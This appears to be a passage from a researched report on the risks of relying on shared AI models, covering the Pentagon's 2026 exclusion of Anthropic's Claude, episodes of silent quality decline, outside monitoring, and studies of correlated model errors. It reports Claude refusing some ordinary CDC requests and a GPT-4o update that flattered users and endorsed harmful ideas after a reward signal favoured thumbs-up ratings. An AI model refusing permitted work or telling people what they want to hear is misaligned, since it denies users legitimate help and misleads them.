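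A mild example of the last problem occurred in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to correct this, and the court found no sign that anyone there suspected malice.

The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, so the fear of remote sabotage does not fit how the Pentagon used Claude. The ordinary commercial Claude, by contrast, is a hosted model that Anthropic can change or withdraw. The Pentagon's models stayed the same until someone replaced them, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new one first. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

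The government had a stronger argument about the next version of Claude. Tests may not reveal every hidden restriction in a new model, so anyone who installs one has to trust the company that trained it. But this applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so its argument depended on its distrust of Anthropic in particular.

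### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges to them go to different courts. One law covers only the military's national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use before Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco. Under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a company appeals directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

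Lin temporarily blocked the orders before her in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same for the other designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". For most of 2026, the wider ban on federal use was therefore on hold, but the Pentagon could keep removing Claude.

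Lin made her ruling permanent on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She noted that Hegseth had proposed declaring Claude essential to national security a few days before he called Anthropic a danger to national security. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, two days after writing his memo, to say that they were "very close" to an agreement.

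The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. It held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, although both courts judged largely the same memo.

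On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed earlier rulings for the government.

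A win for Anthropic would not restore Claude to the people who used it at the Pentagon. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to lawfully choose another supplier, and the Pentagon had done so by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Seven months to replace one model

The most important replacement was of Claude in Maven, a system run by the data company Palantir that sorts and analyses military intelligence. By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to Michael, quoted by the government technology site MeriTalk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September he put the figure at about 90% and said that Maven had moved months earlier.

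In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The process had taken about seven months. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported that the original target was the end of August, but the final removal was delayed because Claude was part of several systems. The replacements came from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI.

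Michael said the move had gone very well and that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. This is weak evidence, because he had written the memo that justified excluding Anthropic and had given statements for the government in the court case. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That comparison is not much use either, because the official blamed the government's platform rather than the models on it. The platform could not run AI agents or connect to an email inbox. There seems to be no public figure for what the change cost or how much work it delayed.

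Civilian agencies had less time to prepare. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services said within days that they were complying, according to the law firm Goodwin. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, removed Anthropic from its catalogue and from a shared AI platform. It is unclear how many agencies went back to Claude after Lin's order in March. But the ban was never complete. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, by April.

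Contractors had to find out what the order covered before they could obey it. Hegseth's post seemed to forbid all business with Anthropic, but Goodwin pointed out that neither law gave Hegseth that power. It advised companies to wait for written changes to their contracts. The Pentagon then told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to add the ban to their contracts.

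In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products and remove them by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). MeriTalk gives 29 September as the general deadline. The search resembled the one for Log4j, since a contractor might have Claude inside a product it had bought from someone else. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling left contractors less certain about what could count as a supply-chain risk.

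### Losing a model that still works

For users, the February 2026 order had much in common with a common-mode failure, although nothing malfunctioned. An intelligence analyst, a Treasury official and an engineer at a defence contractor worked for different organisations on different computers, but all were told to give up the same tool because of one decision. Backup access to Claude through another cloud company would not have helped, because the order covered that too.

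The order affected different organisations than a technical fault would have. It took Claude away from the Pentagon, and from contractors for their military work, but a bank with no government business could still use it. If Anthropic's own computers had failed, the Pentagon's separate copies of Claude would probably have kept running while banks and software companies lost access. Anyone trying to work out who was at risk would have needed to know each organisation's contracts as well as which model it used.

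The order also took effect much more slowly than a fault would. CrowdStrike's customers had no warning, but the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it tested and installed the replacements. This probably explains why there are no reports of serious disruption to military work, even though the loss was permanent, unlike the outages of 3 September, which lasted only hours. The agencies that had to stop immediately had no time to switch, but they seem to have depended on Claude less.

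Michael told reporters that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. Using several suppliers also helps if a government bans one of them or if one withdraws its product, but it helps less when they fail together. ChatGPT and Grok, two of the replacements for Claude, had gone down on the same morning exactly a week before Michael spoke, although the military's classified versions may well run on separate computers.

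## When a change makes a shared AI model worse without stopping it

When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down in September 2026, users got errors or no answer. A hosted model can also stay online while its answers get worse, with no error message to alert users. This is silent degradation, the same kind of failure as when the hospital system miscalculated pregnant women's ages after 1 January 2000. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained three such episodes in some detail. Both companies tested the quality of their models, but each time the tests missed the problem and user complaints helped reveal it.

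### An update that flattered its users

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. On 2 May, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful ideas.

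OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct and another whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

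Suppose that a user shows the model a poor business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but together they weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

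The new version did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help people with bad intentions. In an *A/B test*, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released it, which it has since called "the wrong call".

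The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it partly measured thumbs-up clicks, which the training had just rewarded the model for getting. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar weakness, since they all used wildcards and so never reached the missing value.

Users noticed quickly, although OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the differences to be subtle. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, wrote on 30 April that several journalists had contacted him about it. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

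### Three faults in Claude at the same time

Anthropic took much longer to sort out Claude's problems in the summer of 2025. By late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The company eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run its models:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It began on 5 August, became more common on 29 August and ended on 4 September.
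- A wrong setting on some servers put odd characters or broken code into answers. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, had a hidden fault. A language model writes by scoring the possible next words and choosing among the best few, and this fault sometimes led to worse choices. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

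Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log, gives the dates of the routing error. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the other details. The affected services listed in the log include the programming interface (API) that other companies' software uses to access Claude, so those companies' products could have passed the worse answers on to their customers.

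In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. For the overall share of requests affected, the log has only the phrase "small percentage". If the error occurred at random, someone who sent Sonnet 4 one request in that hour had a 16% chance of encountering it, while someone who sent 20 had a 97% chance of encountering it at least once. Light and heavy users could therefore honestly disagree about whether Claude was broken.

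These complaints had little in common, which made it hard to find a fault by looking for a shared model, type of chip or starting date. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each fault's symptoms and frequency varied by chip. A Haiku user might have seen poor word choices and an Opus user odd characters. A Sonnet user in the last week of August could have encountered both the routing error and the odd characters on the same afternoon. Fixing one fault would not have ended the complaints, so engineers could have wrongly concluded that the repair had failed.

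Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline that users described. In a passage Willison quotes, the company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a broken line of code and then fixes it, a test that scores only the finished program records a success. The user still has to wait for the fix, and Claude won't always make it. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, which made it hard to find examples to study.

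On the Hacker News forum, Mike Hearn pointed to a more basic omission. Anthropic's published test for the compiler fault printed the results but did not automatically check that they were right.

Meanwhile, users had several plausible theories. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*, some suspected the company of cutting quality to save computing power or using a compressed version of the model. Others thought users' conversations might have become too long or their programs too complicated. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand. It had repaired two of the faults by 9 September and dealt with all three by 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing error began.

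### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In March 2026, users began to complain about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The trouble this time came from the software around the model, which controls how long it reasons, what it keeps in memory and what instructions it gets. The model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to that software.

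| Change | Purpose | In force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits | 4 March to 7 April | Less capable answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour without activity | Faster, cheaper restarts | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting reasoning at every later turn |
| Instruction to keep text short | Less wordy answers | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

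All three affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the instruction to be brief also affected the new Opus 4.7.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on purpose. Models generally give better answers when they reason for longer, but Claude Code sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. A notice in the product explained the change and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort.

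The deletion bug was an accident. When a user resumed work after more than an hour away, the software was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once and keep everything from then on. Instead, it kept only the latest piece of reasoning at every turn, so Claude could see which changes it had made but not why. For example, if Claude had worked out that it must not touch a payment form's tax calculation because another program depended on it, it could lose that reasoning after the programmer returned from a long lunch. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug also made each request more expensive, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits early.

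Human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of tests missed this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that some staff also used different versions of Claude Code from the one customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later had two of its own models review the faulty code, with the related code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

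The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final reply. Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. It then withdrew the instruction, though one Reddit user said similar instructions remained in the prompt.

Before Anthropic found the causes, it and its users disagreed about whether Claude Code had got worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis of 6,852 session files that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD. The analysis found that Claude had started reading less code before editing it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data. He said Anthropic had stopped showing users the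 full reasoning, which made Claude appear to reason less.

Anthropic later confirmed Laurenzo's main complaint, that Claude Code had got worse. But the shift in the data began in late February, before any of the three changes, so those changes may not explain all of it.

The changes also made it hard for users to identify the cause. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained in April that he had had two frustrating weeks even with the effort set to maximum. The lower default could not have caused that, but the deletion bug might have. None of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April. The instruction to be brief then took effect on the day Opus 4.7 came out, so anyone whose results got worse that week had good reason to blame the new model.

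Some users doubted themselves instead of the tool. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Muratcan Koylan, an engineer who accused the Claude Code team and some of its admirers of dismissing anyone who raised concerns. Koylan said they "make you start questioning the quality of your own work". Anthropic's early replies didn't help, because they implied that users were largely to blame.

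All three problems were over by 20 April, and none affected the API. A bank whose software called the API directly would therefore have seen no change, though its programmers might have if they used Claude Code. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, and Cowork, another Anthropic product.

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that such complaints go back at least to 2023, when users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" and the company denied any significant change. In the two Claude episodes, something had changed, as users claimed, but they were mostly wrong about what it was.

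### Telling a worse model from a bad day

A small decline is hard to see in everyday use. Suppose a programmer gives Claude ten tasks a day and its success rate drops from 80% to 77%. Average failures rise from 2 a day to 2.3, or about one extra every three days. Some days would have had four failures anyway, and the programmer may also have moved on to harder work.

Asking the same question again doesn't establish whether a model has changed, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, the answer can change. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order of the additions can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is handling. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, rounding can affect which one the model selects, and the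 rest of the answer may then change too.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon gave the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B the same 25,282 test questions twice, with identical settings. About 1.3% of the scores (roughly 330) changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When they changed the hardware or software that ran the model, up to 2.8% changed. The overall score stayed almost the same because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

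Kübler and colleagues test for a real decline by looking only at the questions whose scores changed. If the model is no worse, about half of those changes should be losses. In one test they made the model store part of its working memory less precisely, and 9% of the scores changed. Going by their percentages, about 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. The net loss was less than 1% of all the questions, but chance would produce a split this uneven only about twice in 100,000 tries. In another test they detected a drop of 0.3%.

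Detecting a small drop in accuracy takes many test questions. On a 200-question test, a drop of 3 percentage points means six more wrong answers. If a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong from one version to the next, chance alone often produces a difference of four or five, so six would not stand out. Under the same assumption, a company would need about 1,200 questions to catch a 3-point drop 19 times out of 20, and four times as many to catch a drop half that size.

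The comparison also requires answers from the old version. Anthropic can rerun an earlier system prompt at any time, but a customer of a hosted model may have no access to the old version and must then rely on answers it saved before the change.

### Watching a model from outside

Few outsiders check hosted models regularly. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

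In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model. They send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one word or part of a word in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. These probabilities vary a little between requests, but their averages should stay the same unless somebody changes the model or the system that runs it. Checking one model every hour this way costs about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

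Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 *endpoints*, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two would not give details.

Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models. When a customer uses such a model through a hosting company, the host can compress the weights to save money or alter the software that runs them without changing the model's name.

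The method does not show whether a change made a model better or worse, and nobody has confirmed the 37. It also needs probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models, supplied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that does not need them. It finds prompts whose answers shift noticeably after even a tiny change to the model, then monitors those answers. A trial covered 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

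Neither method would have caught the deletion bug in Claude Code. The API was working normally, and a test that sends a single short prompt never leaves a session idle for an hour. To catch the bug, an outside monitor would have had to use Claude Code as a programmer does, including taking breaks of that length.

### What a rollback leaves behind

OpenAI and Anthropic could undo all these changes centrally, so their customers did not have to visit crashed machines, as CrowdStrike's did, or search for old copies, as Log4j's users did. But a rollback does not correct the answers a model has already given. Splunk's correction did not repair the dates its program had already got wrong, and bad code that Claude wrote in March may likewise still be in use.

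The risk is probably greatest where nobody reads the model's output. A programmer working with Claude can see that it keeps forgetting things and correct it. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in automated work a drop in quality can stay "silent until 3 tasks downstream". If one AI agent summarises a contract and another uses the summary to draft a letter, the first person to notice a mistake may be the one who receives the letter.

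Estimates of how much worse Claude Code became vary widely. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of its code, counting defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. Anthropic's 3% figure covers only the effect of the instruction to be brief, on one evaluation, so the two figures are compatible. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the difference is tiny and the tests compared different models rather than Claude Code before and after the changes.

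Nobody seems to have measured the harm outside these products. Georgetown Law wrote its brief after *The New York Times* reported on people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling", but we can't tell from such stories how many people the April update harmed, or whether it harmed the people in them at all. There is no count of faulty programs, bad decisions or lost working hours, and no evidence that any of the three episodes disrupted hospitals, banks or airlines as the CrowdStrike crash did. Each episode affected only one provider's models, so anyone who suspected a problem could try a competitor's.

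The lack of reported harm is less reassuring here than it was for the outages of September 2026, because a slightly worse program or piece of advice is much easier to miss than a grounded airline. Whoever finds the mistake later may have no reason to connect it with a model update.

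## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Switching to a competitor's model helps only if that model does not make the same mistakes. Researchers have compared hundreds of models on the same questions and found that the models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from weaknesses the models share and how much from some questions being hard.

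*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. The usual worry is that a rare disaster will hit them all. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse without such a disaster, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than any alternative.

### Two firms and three candidates

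In one example, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one that a single supplier offers to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate still available on the ranking it uses.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. Each such pair divides the probability by 2 for a firm's own ranking and by 2.15 for the shared ranking. Ana then comes first 57% of the time in a firm's own ranking and 59% of the time in the shared one. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

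| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 2.241 | 2.230 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 2.272 | 2.233 |

A firm gains by using the shared ranking whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 2.233 each, although they would each get 2.241 if both kept their own rankings. They do worse with the shared ranking because they both repeat its mistakes. If it puts Ana last, neither firm hires her, which happens 12.9% of the time. With separate rankings, the second firm often hires Ana after the first overlooks her, so she goes without a job only 11.6% of the time.

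This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey longer even though each driver is right to take it. The loss here is only about 0.4%, and the firms would do better by sharing the ranking if it were slightly more accurate and put Ana first 61% of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. One is about 4%. In another example, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552.

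They prove that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate shared ranking produces the paradox if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every other model. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard way to describe imperfect rankings, it makes no difference whether equally accurate firms share a ranking. With 15 candidates and one kind of random error, a firm can do better by copying its rival's ranking.

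A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), calculates the most that a hiring market of this general kind can lose and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there.

The example also assumes that the firms' own rankings make independent mistakes. If both tend to overlook Ana for the same reason, a second ranking is worth much less. Similarly, a hospital and a bank that choose different AI models benefit from the variety only if those models make mistakes on different questions.

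### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two good models agree most of the time because both are right, so researchers have to separate shared mistakes from shared correct answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. Their data came from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University.

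| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict. Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, where the models' designs are public, sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8 points.

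On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer in how often models made the same mistakes. By Kim and colleagues' statistical estimates, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%.

Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, stood out because they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. Such close agreement suggests that they had something important in common, but a customer choosing between them would have had no way of knowing that.

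Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and found the same trend. They start from the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. The basic score is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

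If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

They applied it to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with other developers' models in the same group, so that similarities between one company's own models would not inflate the result. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind most organisations use.

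The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, but the evidence on newer models is similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. The error correlation between frontier models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Between a frontier model and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07. The correlation averaged 0.44 across all pairs of the six frontier models, so asking all six gives about as much independent information as asking two models that make unrelated mistakes. The pattern was weaker on a second set of questions, about safety, where the Gemini models were hardly more alike than the open-weight ones.

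### Better models make fewer mistakes

A rising error correlation does not necessarily mean that models fail together more often, because better models also make fewer mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the relationship. If two models are wrong with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both are wrong with probability

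*pq* + *r*√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)]

If two models with error rates *p* and *q* make mistakes independently, both are wrong on a fraction *pq* of questions. Any difference from *pq* comes from correlation between their mistakes. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models are both wrong on 0.5% of questions. If the weaker model also gets wrong every question the better one does, both are wrong on 5%.

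For example, two weak models that are each wrong on 20% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, are both wrong on 8.8% of questions. Two better models with an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.6 are both wrong on only 3.1%. Their errors are twice as strongly correlated, but they fail together about a third as often. The second model is still less useful as a check on the first, because when one of the better models is wrong, the other is also wrong 62% of the time, compared with 44% for the weak models.

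Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models from five families true and false claims to judge, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

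### Why rival models might share mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the same errors and omissions can affect all of the models. Similarly, programmers before 2000 wrote separate programs that relied on the same assumption about dates.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes how an omission from shared training data can mislead every model trained on it. If one qualified loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual work history, a set of 1,000 training examples has a 37% chance of omitting the group. If five banks train their models on a set that omits it, all five may have no evidence that such people repay their loans, and an applicant rejected by one bank may also be rejected by the others. If each bank collects its own 1,000 examples, the chance that all five sets omit the group is only 0.7%.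 A single shared set of 5,000 examples would reduce the risk just as much.

This explains only one kind of shared mistake. Companies also use similar architectures and similar methods of training with human ratings, and nobody has established how much each contributes.

### Forecasts with the same errors

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested models on predictions instead of exam questions. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. He defined the error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

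This measure would give a high average even for forecasters with nothing in common. If two people each picked every probability at random between 0 and 100%, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors he says typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. That comparison is fair only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, which is better evidence of a common bias.

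Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and checked whether the Metaculus community's forecasts had moved towards the models' later answers. They had moved slightly that way, but forecasts also tend to move towards the truth as news comes in. Once he allowed for that, he found no clear effect of the models (*p* = 0.36). With so few questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so the result is weak evidence that the models had no effect.

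The Metaculus community was also much more accurate than any of the models, so its members had little reason to copy them. People with less forecasting experience might rely on a model more.

Before ChatGPT launched, people on Metaculus overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subjects as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, but five subjects are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

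### Hard questions and shared blind spots

Models may also fail together because a question is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that measurements of monoculture depend on what the researcher counts as ordinary agreement and which models are compared. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan on the hiring example, so they are partly criticizing their own earlier work.

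Two models' mistakes can be correlated even if the models share nothing except the test they take. For example, on a test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, two models might each get 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones wrong, with independent mistakes within each set. On average, both would be wrong on 0.5 easy questions and 24.5 hard ones, or 25 in total. But each model is wrong on 40% of the whole test, so someone who looked only at overall accuracy would expect both to be wrong on 16. The extra nine questions produce a correlation of 0.38.

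Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in data from the same two leaderboards. They also accounted for some wrong answers being more plausible than others, which could explain why models so often choose the same one. On Helm, most of the apparent correlation between models' errors disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This doesn't settle the matter, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same wrong date for a treaty, all of them would miss a question about it, and the method would count the question as hard instead of detecting a shared mistake. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the models' mistakes looked unrelated. The correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models, some of which got those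 questions right.

Jo and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models on HELM are independent or too similar for the method to reveal what they share. The evidence is clearer for the Hugging Face models, which fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who developed them than to which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the monoculture there is real.

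Other results also suggest that question difficulty only partly explains shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the frontier models shared many errors with one another but few with open-weight models. If difficulty alone caused the shared errors, the open-weight models should have missed many of the same questions, though their more frequent errors on other questions could have hidden some of the overlap.

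Mistakes on hard questions can harm someone who relies on the answers as much as mistakes from a shared blind spot, but a second model is more help with hard questions. In the test with 50 hard questions, it would correctly answer 30% of those the first model missed. If both models had learned the same falsehood, the second would never catch the mistake.

### Whether the same people lose out everywhere

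If many employers use the same model, they may all reject an applicant it scores poorly. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 models that scored real CVs against job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a different model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

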